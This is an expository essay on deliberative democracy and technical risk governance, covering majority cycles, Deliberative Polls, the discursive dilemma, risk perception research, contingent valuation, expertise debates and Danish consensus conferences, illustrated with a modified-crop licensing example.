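List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, considers a similar objection, that nobody should rely on a voting method that works only when opinions happen to form a convenient pattern. He replies by comparing the choice of a voting method to building a house. Any house will collapse in a strong enough earthquake, yet British builders do not follow Californian standards, because strong earthquakes are very unlikely in Britain. Likewise, he argues, a group may use majority voting if cycles are sufficiently improbable, and discussion beforehand can make them less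 so.

That standard is sensible, but British builders have long records of earthquakes. A ministry that asks about a new crop, with options few people have considered, has no comparable record of how opinions are likely to be distributed. It would have to find out how discussion affects people's rankings.

### Agreeing on what the issue is

List explains how discussion could bring order through meta-agreement, which is agreement on what an issue is about without agreement on the answer. In his account, people first settle on one dimension, such as how tightly the state should control the crop. They then agree on where each option lies, with a ban at one end, free sale at the other and licensing between them. Finally, each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it.

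List regards the first step as the hardest because it usually involves values. The second is often a matter of fact, and the third a matter of consistency. He thinks people are more likely to agree on the question than on the answer.

The merchants in the original cycle are a problem for this account. They could accept that the issue is state control, and that licensing lies between a ban and free sale, and still prefer either a ban or free sale to licensing. Aldred had made the same point using hair as an example. People can agree that the issue is hair colour, but colours have no natural order. Length does have an order, but someone who agrees that length is the issue may still prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between.

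Ottonelli and Porello think a defender of meta-agreement can answer this, but only by making meta-agreement much more demanding. The defender can say that the person who likes both extremes is not really judging by length. She may be judging by how fashionable the hair looks, just as the merchants are judging by what each policy does to small firms. But then people must agree on more than the name of a dimension. They must also rank the options by that dimension alone.

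They must also attach the same meaning to the words and agree on the relevant facts. Suppose the panel decides that the choice is between productivity and fairness. For the options to fall on one line, a more productive policy must always be less fair. A farmer who thinks licensing is both fairer and more productive than a ban does not see the options that way, and neither does anyone who doubts that free sale would raise yields. Ottonelli and Porello point out that in many political disputes people share a goal but disagree about which policy would achieve it. That disagreement arises at the step List considered easier.

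Ottonelli and Porello conclude that agreeing on the answer can be easier than agreeing on the question. For example, feminists and liberals with very different ideas of equality have supported the same gender quotas. Similarly, an ecologist might want the crop banned to protect skylarks, and a nationalist might want it banned because the seed company is foreign. A discussion that tried to give them one understanding of the issue could end their agreement on the ban. Ottonelli and Porello also warn against calling people irrational when their rankings do not fit the line, because until people rank the options, nobody can be sure that they meant the same thing by "fairness".

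These are strong objections to meta-agreement as a goal for a diverse society, but weaker objections to the mixed model. Ottonelli and Porello accept that very different opinions can be single-peaked, and that discussion might produce this pattern without any shared understanding. The pattern also doesn't have to include everyone. List cites studies in which majorities were likely to be consistent when 75 per cent of people, or even fewer, had single-peaked preferences.

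### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls allow researchers to compare people's rankings before and after discussion. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend discussing the issue. Between 130 and 350 people usually take part. Before the weekend, organisers send them briefing materials with arguments for and against each policy. Participants then talk in randomly assigned small groups and put questions from those groups to panels of competing experts and policymakers. Moderators try to ensure that everyone speaks and nobody dominates, without pushing the group towards or away from consensus. At the end, participants answer the original questions again. Organisers have since held polls of this kind about AI.

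*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine such polls to run the first test of whether discussion makes preferences more nearly single-peaked. Participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen questions. Nine of the questions concerned electricity in Texas. The others were about Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and, around New Haven, Connecticut, an airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue.

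The team looked for the ordering of the options that fitted the most people's rankings, and recorded the proportion it fitted as a score. In the crop example, any ordering fits at most two of the three original groups, so the score is 66 out of 99, or 0.67. It rises to 1 after the merchants change their second choice. If nobody is indifferent between any of the options, the lowest possible score is 0.67 with three options, 0.33 with four and 0.13 with five.

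The score rose by 0.101 on average, which means that about ten more people in every hundred fitted a common line after the weekend. The size of the rise depended heavily on how much attention the public had already paid to the issue.

| Earlier public attention | Questions | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, revenue sharing) | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply) | 3 | +0.116 |
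| High (head of state, monarchy, airport) | 3 | −0.006 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on revenue sharing in New Haven. The options there had an obvious order, from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. The team had expected both patterns, reasoning that people who had heard years of argument about the monarchy would gain little more from a weekend of discussion, and that an obvious order would be easier to find.

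In one Texan poll, the score rose from 0.405 to 0.556 even though participants' first choices became more evenly spread. At the start, 103 of the 149 recorded first choices were for wind and solar power. Afterwards, only 65 of 224 were, and conservation led with 115. Across the thirteen questions, agreement on a favourite fell slightly on average.

Aldred had suggested that participants might just copy the opinions of politicians they liked, whose views already fall on a line. To test this, List and colleagues took the ten issues on which the polls had asked enough factual questions and divided participants by how many they answered correctly at the end. The score rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. On the Australian question, it rose from 0.793 to 0.878 in the better-informed half and fell from 0.860 to 0.682 in the other half. Copying alone would not obviously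 produce this difference. But people who finish a weekend well informed may also have started it more interested or better educated, so the comparison cannot prove that learning caused the change.

An experiment within the New Haven poll gives firmer evidence that the discussion mattered. Participants were split into two groups, one discussing the airport first and the other revenue sharing. In each group, opinions on revenue sharing became more orderly mainly while the group was discussing it, so the briefing papers and conversations at home cannot explain most of the effect.

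The results still do not show that discussion removes majority cycles, because there were no cycles to begin with. On all thirteen questions, one option could beat every other in pairwise votes both before and after the weekend, even where fewer than a quarter of participants fitted the best line. List and colleagues describe the benefit as protection against possible cycles. Their measure also cannot show whether people who fitted a common line shared an understanding of the issue, so it does not answer Ottonelli and Porello's objection.

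Riker accepted that discussion could make majorities consistent, but expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that a question can be important without being prominent. Few Texans had thought about how to generate their electricity, though they all depended on it. New technical questions are often like this, which makes them good candidates for the mixed model. But the evidence comes mostly from one kind of question in one American state, and from groups of a few hundred people. Nobody has shown that a whole electorate would respond the same way.

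### Majorities that contradict themselves

A public body usually has to give reasons as well as rank policies. Suppose all 99 people agree that the ministry should ban the crop if and only if its pollen spreads to other fields and buffer zones fail to contain it, but they disagree about whether these conditions hold.

| Group | Does the pollen spread? | Do buffer zones fail? | Should the ministry ban the crop? |
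|---|---|---|---|
| 33 organic growers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 agronomists | Yes | No | No |
| 33 arable farmers | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 66 to 33 | Yes, 66 to 33 | No, 66 to 33 |

Although each person's opinions are consistent, the majority accepts both of the claims that together require a ban and still rejects the ban. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in the 1980s in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a defendant did something, and a majority may find that his contract forbade it, yet a majority may also find that he did not break the contract. Theorists call the general version the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements can produce a complete and consistent set for every combination of consistent individual opinions while treating all people and all propositions alike.

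The ministry could hold votes only on the premises, here the two factual claims, and draw the conclusion itself. Pettit calls this the "collectivization of reason", because the group as a whole reasons from claims it has accepted. The ministry would then ban the crop and could publish two reasons, each supported by 66 people, but 66 people oppose the ban itself.

The ministry could instead hold a single vote on whether to ban the crop. The crop would stay legal, as most people want, but the ministry would struggle to explain why. If an organic grower asked, it could not say that the pollen doesn't spread, because 66 people think it does, or that buffer zones work, because 66 think they fail. It could only report that a majority opposed a ban for conflicting reasons. Sunstein has defended such agreements, which he calls incompletely theorised, and they let people settle a matter without first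 resolving every question behind it.

List notes that voting on premises better fits the deliberative emphasis on reasons, while voting on the conclusion suits a more minimal idea of democracy. The case for voting on premises is stronger when an official body must justify its decision to the people who lose by it and apply the same reasoning to the next crop. If the ministry has to rule on modified wheat next year, it can reuse the finding that pollen spreads and buffer zones fail, but a 66 to 33 tally gives it no principle to apply.

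But voting on premises gives power to whoever chooses the premises. An official who wanted to avoid a ban could hold votes on whether the pollen spreads and whether to ban the crop. The group would vote yes on the first and no on the second, which together imply that buffer zones work, although two thirds of the group believe they fail. The agronomists could also prevent a ban by lying. If they voted that the pollen does not spread, that premise would lose by 66 to 33 and the argument for a ban would fail.

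List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting* describes the underlying choice as a trilemma. Outside the simplest decisions, a procedure can do only two of three things: accept every reasonable mixture of opinions, follow the majority on each question, and give consistent answers. Voting on the premises gives up the majority's view of the ban, while voting on the conclusion keeps that view but leaves the group with no consistent set of reasons for it. In the mixed model, a third option, the group follows the majority on every question and hopes that discussion makes it rare for opinions to combine in ways that produce inconsistent answers.

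That hope is reasonable in this example, because a field trial might persuade the arable farmers that the pollen does spread. They already think buffer zones fail, so they would then support a ban, and the majority's judgements would be consistent. But in 2002, List knew of no research on whether discussion has this effect on linked judgements in practice.

Discussion can make a group's factual judgements worse while making each member's better. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have studied this trade-off, which arises because people who talk to one another no longer judge independently. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority then has about a 98 per cent chance of being right. Now suppose discussion raises each person's chance to 80 per cent, but only because everyone follows one of three persuasive speakers,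 each with about a third of the group behind them. Even if the speakers judge independently of one another, the majority's chance falls to about 90 per cent.

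## Arguments about public judgement on technical risk, 1969 to 2017

A group that knows little about a subject may follow a few persuasive speakers. In the 1960s some engineers thought they could avoid this problem by looking at how people behaved and ignoring what they said about risk. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, set out the method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Kates and Kasperson (1983), in *Comparative risk analysis of technological hazards (a review)*, date the practice of comparing the risks of technologies to that article.

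Starr estimated how many deaths various activities caused and how much money each activity was worth to the people exposed. He drew three tentative conclusions. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply. The risk they accepted rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. Starr later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the ordinary risks of living, as Khlaaf and West (2025) note in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*.

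This method is aggregative, but instead of holding a ballot it treats every decision to ski or to take a job in a mine as a vote. A ministry that used it for the modified oilseed rape would not need to ask anyone about the crop. It would estimate the crop's benefit, look up the risk people accept for a similar benefit, and check whether the crop's risk was lower.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce the figures from Starr's own data. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify only 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, Starr had four data points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. The other three gave roughly a sixth power, so doubling the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. The two fitted lines also crossed, which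 made any fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave $100. They acknowledged that Starr had properly qualified his results, but complained that others were quoting those results as if they were laws of behaviour.

People put up with many risks they do not accept, and this is the main difficulty, which better data would not remove. A man who works in the only mine in the valley may think it far too dangerous but, like Elster's fox, he has adjusted to what he can get. Accident records show that he went down the mine, but not what he believed about the danger or what else he could have done.

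### What people mean by "risky"

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues asked people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. In half of the judgements, participants said the activity should be safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?*, report that only 40 per cent of the original judgements called the existing risk acceptable. If these answers were sincere, Starr could not infer from current death rates that people accepted the risks.

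Participants also rated each activity on nine scales, such as how voluntary, new or controllable its risk was. Two factors explained most of the variation in these ratings. *Dread risk* covers hazards that are catastrophic, likely to be fatal and instinctively frightening, and in later studies it also included hazards people cannot control. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

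In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty items, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The laypeople gave a very low figure when asked to estimate deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year, so they were using "risk" to mean more than expected deaths.

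Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version online in 2013 with 75 usable participants from across the United States. The order in which people ranked the risks had hardly changed, and the same two factors accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the ratings. In 1978 people had wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, and had tolerated somewhat more risk from beneficial activities, but neither pattern reappeared. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average they considered that level of risk about acceptable. Once the researchers allowed for the other characteristics, activities that people considered more controllable had higher risk scores, so the role of control is less simple than summaries of this research often suggest.

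Researchers disagreed about how governments should respond to public dread. Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* that society overreacts to unlikely but memorable dangers and neglects familiar ones such as driving and diet. Starr made a similar argument in a letter to a newspaper columnist, warning against "policies drawn from the viscera rather than from the brain". Slovic thought the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that experts left out.

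Each side is right about some of the characteristics. People can reasonably object more strongly to a risk that someone else imposes on them, or to one that could kill a whole town at once. Fearing a hazard more because of a recent film about it is harder to defend. A survey of dread combines these reactions into one score, so the ministry would have to hear people's reasons to separate them.

### Prices and reasons

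Economists instead used *contingent valuation* surveys, in which researchers describe something that nobody can buy, such as the survival of skylarks on farmland, and ask people what they would pay for it. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* imagines each household sending the government a ballot that states the most it would give. Officials then add up the amounts and compare the total with the cost.

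Such ballots add up how much people would pay for each outcome. Suppose 900 households would each pay £5 a year to keep the crop out of their district, and 100 farming households would each pay £60 a year to be allowed to grow it. The crop would lose a vote by 900 to 100, but the valuation would favour it by £6,000 to £4,500 a year. Like bargaining, this method reflects how much people care but favours those with more money.

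The method became important in American courts after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Economists working for the state estimated from a survey that American households would pay about $2.8 billion in total to prevent another such spill, although most would never visit the coast. A government panel co-chaired by Kenneth Arrow, known for his impossibility theorem, considered whether such figures were credible. In 1993 it concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, and it recommended asking people how they would vote on a programme with a stated cost.

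Some survey answers were hard to interpret as prices. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People may have been expressing support for birds in general. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people construct such preferences while answering and that the usual survey is too demanding. They propose first helping people work through the separate values at stake. Their argument resembles Manin's claim that citizens have no settled will before they discuss a question.

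The philosopher Mark Sagoff (1981) objected to pricing risk at all. *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* begins in Lewiston, New York, where the government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. Parents there had heard of leukaemia among local children. Officials told them that smokers ran greater risks, and one speaker suggested that they would choose to live near the site if they knew the facts and decided in a free market. Sagoff thought the parents had good reason to be furious.

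He argued that people have one set of preferences as consumers and another as citizens. He admitted that he had fixed a couple of traffic tickets and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office, and that his car, which had an "Ecology Now" sticker, leaked oil wherever he parked it. A survey of what he would pay measures what he wants for himself, but not his judgement of what his society ought to do, which he expresses when he votes.

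That judgement comes with reasons, and other people can dispute them. Sagoff pointed out that cost-benefit analysts argue that policy should be efficient and expect others to consider the argument, rather than asking one another how much they would pay for efficiency. He thought they should consider the arguments of workers and environmentalists in the same way. In *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods* (1998), he called for a method more like a jury, in which people discuss the public interest and try to reach agreement. Advocates of citizens' juries, in which a small panel hears witnesses and then reports, made the same case.

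Sagoff had already pronounced the economists' approach dead in 1993, in *Environmental Economics An Epitaph*. Raymond Kopp, an economist who had worked on the *Exxon Valdez* survey, had replied in *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving* that preferences don't have to be selfish. He argued that people can prefer a society that protects wild places, and that economists can measure how much they would give up for it. He also thought that ethical commitments have a price, since he gave less to charity when money was short. His main point was that somebody has to weigh skylarks against cheaper oil. Economists take the weights from people's own choices, but he thought philosophers wanted to set the weights themselves, which he called paternalism.

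Kopp is right that an ethical view can appear in a survey, but the survey records only how much the person would pay for it. An organic grower might say it is unjust for her to bear the cost of her neighbour's pollen. She may be wrong, and a farmer might persuade her of that, but recording her view as £40 does not help anyone judge whether it is right. The charge of paternalism also fits a jury poorly, because jurors are citizens rather than philosophers. A fairer objection is that they are only a few citizens, and the rest did not ask them to decide. A jury cannot avoid trade-offs either. If it bans the crop, it has decided that the skylarks are worth at least what the farmers lose, even if it never states the sum.

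Brouwer, Powe and colleagues (1999) observe in *Public Attitudes to Contingent Valuation and Public Consultation* that deliberative alternatives to contingent valuation also contain value judgements, and they find support for using both methods. As a compromise, Howarth and Wilson propose in *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation* that a small group talk until it agrees on a price. Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation*, tried group valuation of the benefits people get from nature. Most participants were satisfied with the result, especially those who felt that the others had heard them, which is evidence of perceived legitimacy among those who took part.

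### Fiorino's reasons and Webler's tests

By 1990 American regulators were using surveys, hearings, negotiations and citizens' panels, with little agreement on what each was for. In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the Environmental Protection Agency, distinguished three reasons for involving the public.

- **Substantive.** Ordinary people's judgements about risk can be as sound as those of experts, because they notice problems and consequences that experts miss.
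- **Normative.** Citizens have a right to take part in decisions that affect them, and leaving these decisions to experts is incompatible with democracy.
- **Instrumental.** Participation makes decisions easier to accept and carry out.

The instrumental, substantive and normative reasons for involving the public can lead to different decisions. A ministry with only the instrumental reason should choose an advertising campaign over a hearing if the campaign would calm the public just as well and cost less. A ministry with only the substantive reason could stop inviting people once they had nothing new to tell it. Only the normative reason still applies when the public is both badly informed and content not to take part.

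Fiorino judged each method by whether amateurs took part directly, shared in the decision, talked face to face over a period of time, and had some equality with officials and experts. A survey fails most of these tests. A referendum gives citizens real power but does not require them to meet.

Negotiated rulemaking applies the interest-based conception to regulation. An agency invites industry, campaigners and other affected groups to draft a rule together. The groups have real influence, but they send professionals, and people with no organisation to represent them are left out. Supporters expected the method to save time and prevent lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules with its others and found no clear saving in time and no fewer lawsuits. A group that signs an agreement may still sue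 if it disagrees about what the agreement meant.

The social scientist Thomas Webler took a fuller set of tests from Habermas. In his 1995 essay *"Right" Discourse in Citizen Participation*, he judged a process by whether it is fair and competent. It is fair if everyone affected has an equal chance to attend, raise topics, question and answer others, and help to decide. Webler applied these requirements to setting the agenda and choosing the moderator as well as to the discussion, because an organiser can rig a meeting before it opens.

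A process is competent if participants have the information they need and use the best available ways to settle disputed claims. Habermas had argued that a speaker implicitly claims to be intelligible, correct about the facts, justified by shared norms and sincere. Webler asked how a meeting would check each of these claims. If the seed company's scientist says that a 50-metre bare strip is "adequate", someone should be able to ask what the word means, see the pollen counts, dispute how much contamination growers ought to bear, and find out who pays the scientist.

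The two standards can conflict, since time spent teaching newcomers to read pollen data is time not spent discussing what to do. The tests also cover only the meeting itself, so a hearing could pass all of them and the minister could still ignore its report. In a study published in 2001, Webler and his colleagues Seth Tuler and Rob Krueger asked people in New England and New York what made a good process and found five different views. One emphasised equal power among participants and another responsible leadership, so the public did not simply share Habermas's standards.

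### *Understanding Risk*, step by step

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, told federal agencies to distinguish clearly between scientists' assessment of a risk and officials' decisions about what to do about it. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a later committee of the council concluded that agencies had often carefully analysed the wrong question. For example, an agency might spend years calculating cancer deaths from an incinerator when the neighbours were more worried about asthma, or wanted to know why it was being built in their district.

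The committee recommended an *analytic-deliberative process*. Analysis meant using rigorous methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation meant discussing an issue and reflecting on it together. Each would guide the other from the start, and officials, scientists and the people affected would all take part. The table applies the steps to the crop.

| Step | Analysis | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
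| Formulate the problem | Review what earlier trials found | Decide whether the issue is pollen, wildlife, ownership of seed or all of these |
| Design the process | Estimate how long each study would take | Agree on who takes part and how to handle disputes |
| Select options and outcomes | Work out which options are feasible | Decide which harms and benefits to measure |
| Gather information | Run field trials and surveys | Question the methods and suggest where to look |
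| Synthesise | Summarise the results and their uncertainty | Check that the summary answers what people asked |

The ministry would then decide, carry out the decision and see what happened. At any step, the participants might discover a reason to return to an earlier one. If a beekeeper asked during the field trials whether anyone was counting hives, the group might have to revise its list of outcomes.

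The committee did not expect this to end every controversy, and it left the legal power to decide with the agency. It also thought routine decisions needed much less effort than new or bitterly disputed ones. These limits were sensible, but they leave the process open to Shapiro's complaint about advisory bodies, that nobody has a clear reason to listen to them. The committee could reply that once an agency has asked people what to measure, it will find it awkward to report on something else.

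### Who is competent to judge

Asking everyone what to measure is different from letting everyone help interpret the measurements, and a dispute about Cumbrian sheep shows why the difference matters. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials said the restrictions would last three weeks, but they lasted for years because the caesium stayed available to plants, and therefore to sheep, in the largely acid peat of the hills. Scientists had assumed it would bind to the soil, as it does in clay.

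The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that they had predicted other mistakes. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment. Wynne concluded that the farmers had relevant knowledge, and that the scientists had damaged their credibility by ignoring it and sounding too certain.

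The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a narrower lesson in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They thought the sheep farmers should have taken part in the technical work because they were experts without formal qualifications, but that this didn't justify including people with no experience of sheep. They worried that scholars in their field had shown scientists' fallibility so thoroughly that they could no longer explain why anyone's technical opinion should count for more than anyone else's.

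Collins and Evans distinguished *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, enough command of its language to hold a useful conversation with the people who do that work. In their view, only people with relevant expertise of some kind should settle technical questions, while every citizen keeps an equal say in the politics. A farm worker who has sprayed weedkiller for thirty years would join the discussion of how it drifts, while a shopper with strong views on modified food would have no part in the technical discussion but an equal vote on whether to allow the crop.

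Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans asked who was qualified to answer a question but took the question itself for granted. Institutions tend to define public issues as issues of risk, and then find that the public lacks expertise in risk. If a ministry asks whether a crop's pollen travels more than 50 metres, a shopper has nothing to contribute. But officials who call her incompetent may have substituted that question for her own questions about why the country needs the crop, who will own the seed and what the company will do if its predictions fail.

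This is a good argument about who should set the question, but it does not show that just anyone can answer it. Once the ministry needs to know how far pollen travels, the botanist's measurement is worth more than the shopper's guess, however the question arose. Collins and Evans therefore have a strong case on narrow questions that everyone agrees to ask. But technical work keeps raising new questions about what to measure and what should count. A team that counts skylarks has to choose which fields to survey, in which season, and whether a nest that fails in June counts as a loss, and each choice affects what the ministry will later treat as fact.

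In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), Collins and Evans left the final decision to elected politicians. They proposed a committee of natural and social scientists to report how strongly experts agreed. Ministers could overrule the experts, but they would have to do so openly and could not pretend that the experts were divided when they were not. This protects the public from ministers who misrepresent expert opinion, but it offers less protection when the experts agree on an answer to the wrong question.

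### Citizens set aims, experts choose means

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that citizens should have an equal say in choosing a society's aims, and that politicians, officials and experts should work out how to achieve them. This division of work makes democracy possible for people with jobs and families. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) explains that, in his view, citizens need only a general capacity to understand policies and institutions. The essay adds Aristotle's remark that the person who lives in a house is a better judge of it than the builder.

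According to Khlaaf and West, even Starr came to think that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when experts take over the decision.

The division is attractive in practice because citizens are asked about matters on which they have some authority, and they gain a standard for judging officials. If voters choose to protect small farms and the farms disappear, the minister has failed, whatever her models predicted. Christiano also recognised that citizens need some assurance that experts are pursuing the chosen aims rather than their own. He thought this assurance could come from disagreement among experts, and from people who understand enough of a specialism to question its members and explain the answers to others. These people resemble the interactional experts of Collins and Evans.

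But aims and means are often hard to separate, even in a simple measurement. Slovic borrowed an example from Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Whether mining became safer depends on whether one cares about the nation's coal supply or about the miners, and a statistician who publishes only one of the figures makes that choice for the reader.

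The philosopher Heather Douglas found a similar problem in laboratory work. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers but disagreed about how many showed cancer caused by dioxin. A scientist who has to classify a borderline slide risks either a false alarm or a missed danger, and Douglas argued that deciding which error to risk requires judging which would be worse.

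The ministry's trial on bees would involve the same judgement. Suppose its scientists accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring the crop harmful, and the trial would then miss a real harm of a certain size 40 per cent of the time. With a standard one-sided test, accepting a 20 per cent chance instead would reduce the chance of missing that harm to about 15 per cent. The seed company would prefer the first rule and the beekeepers the second. Neither rule is more scientific than the other, and a citizen who asked only for "a crop that is safe for bees" has not chosen between them.

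Christiano's defenders can answer that citizens could choose how to trade off one kind of error against another, since such trade-offs are aims. A panel could tell the scientists that it would rather reject a harmless crop than approve a harmful one. That works for the few choices that matter most, but a single risk assessment contains hundreds of others, and nobody will convene a panel on each. Citizens also revise their aims when they learn what is possible, so the division of labour is best understood as a rule about who makes the final decision on each question, with citizens and scientists informing each other throughout. *Understanding Risk* recommended something close to this.

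### The argument from cognitive diversity

Christiano gave citizens authority over aims without claiming that they were good at solving problems. Hélène Landemore made that stronger claim in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. She relied on the jury theorem and on a 2004 result by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, who argued that a varied group can do better than a group of the most able individuals.

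Hong and Page simulated people looking for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Every searcher had a rule of three step lengths. She tried each in turn, moved whenever a step took her higher, and stopped when none did. The next member of her group then started where she had stopped. Groups of ten searchers chosen at random reached an average height of about 94.5, while groups of the ten who did best alone reached about 92.6. The best searchers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

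Landemore inferred that a large and inclusive group would usually handle political problems better than a small group of clever people who think alike. Political questions are unpredictable, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking will help. The simplest way to get variety is to include many people, and when there was no room for everyone, she favoured choosing participants by lot. In one of her examples, residents of a New Haven neighbourhood, officials and others considered one idea after another for stopping muggings near a bridge, and eventually settled on solar-powered lights.

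*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, argues that the assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem come close to guaranteeing its conclusion. In the theorem, the "best" group consists in effect of copies of one person, who can add nothing to her own work, while the random group is so large that somebody in it can always improve on an answer that is not yet the best. The simulation does not have quite this defect, but the values on its ring are random, so skill in one place does not predict skill in another. Patrick Grim and colleagues reported in 2019 that groups of the best searchers can outperform random groups when the landscape is smoother and expertise carries over. Pollen dispersal is probably more like that, since a botanist who has studied one crop knows something about the next.

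The political philosopher Jason Brennan objected in *Against Democracy* (2016) that real voters are neither as competent nor as varied as Landemore's argument requires. If most voters share a misconception, adding more of them does little to correct it. Landemore can reply that a panel may call experts as witnesses, and that experts also share misconceptions, as the sheep farmers discovered. This is a reasonable case for having varied people deliberate with experts, but not for replacing the experts.

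A more basic limit of Hong and Page's model is its assumption that everyone agrees which points on the ring are higher. The ministry's participants might agree in this way about how to keep contamination below a fixed level with the least loss of land, and a beekeeper or a farm worker could well suggest a layout that no agronomist had considered. But when the question is whether to license the crop at all, the seed merchant and the organic grower may disagree about which layouts are improvements, so the search has no common direction.

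## Citizens' panels on technical questions and their authority, 1987 to 2026

Some governments had been trying to let varied people deliberate with experts for decades before Landemore argued for it. In 1985 the Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology to encourage public debate about new technologies. In 1987 the Board asked a small panel of ordinary Danes to assess gene technology in industry and agriculture.

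### How a mini-public works

The Danish format is called a consensus conference. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the Board's description of it. The organisers send invitations to, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen adults. They select 14 of those who want to take part, varying age, sex, education, occupation and region as widely as possible. The panel spends two weekends studying briefing materials, decides which questions the conference should answer and helps to choose the experts.

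The conference lasts three days and is open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions. On the second morning, the panel and the audience question them further. The panel then withdraws to write its report, looking for wording that every member can accept. On the third day, it presents the report to the experts and the press. The experts may correct factual errors but may not change the panel's opinions. The report then goes to members of parliament. AI companies have since adopted parts of this procedure for their own forums, and campaigners have proposed assemblies on AI.

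An organiser could try to get a particular answer by choosing the witnesses or steering the discussion. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes two safeguards against this. The facilitator should be impartial and have no expertise in the subject, and an outside committee should oversee the selection of citizens, the briefing materials and the list of experts.

Random selection determines only who is invited, and those who accept may differ from those who decline. Fourteen people are also too few to be a representative sample of a country. Suppose 60 per cent of adults would support a licence for the modified oilseed rape if they heard the evidence. A purely random panel of 14 would have about a 31 per cent chance of lacking a majority for the licence, compared with less than 1 per cent for a panel of 150. Hendriks notes that small panels are meant to have diverse members and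 are not claimed to be statistically representative.

The German sociologist Peter Dienel involved more people with the *planning cell*, which he devised in the early 1970s. Organisers run many panels of about 25 people through the same four-day programme. In Bavaria, 425 people in 18 cells discussed consumer protection in 2001 and 2002, after outbreaks of mad cow disease. Since participants don't hear the discussions in other cells, the organisers have to combine the results, and their reports contain more figures and fewer qualifications than those that citizens write themselves. A planning cell project is therefore partly aggregative as well as discursive.

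### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Board held 22 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2002. Some preceded changes in policy. After the first, parliament decided not to fund work on gene technology in animals under a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament decided against irradiating any food except dried spices. The Board partly credits its conferences for a ban on using genetic tests in hiring and insurance.

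Other conferences had little or no effect, and members of parliament were never obliged to consider the reports. Hendriks warns that even where policy changed, parties and expert committees had often recommended the same thing, so it is difficult to know whose advice led to the change. In March 1999, 14 citizens considered genetically modified food. They asked for strict regulation rather than a complete ban, as well as measures against monopolies and more public research so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) has no information on whether any of these recommendations became policy.

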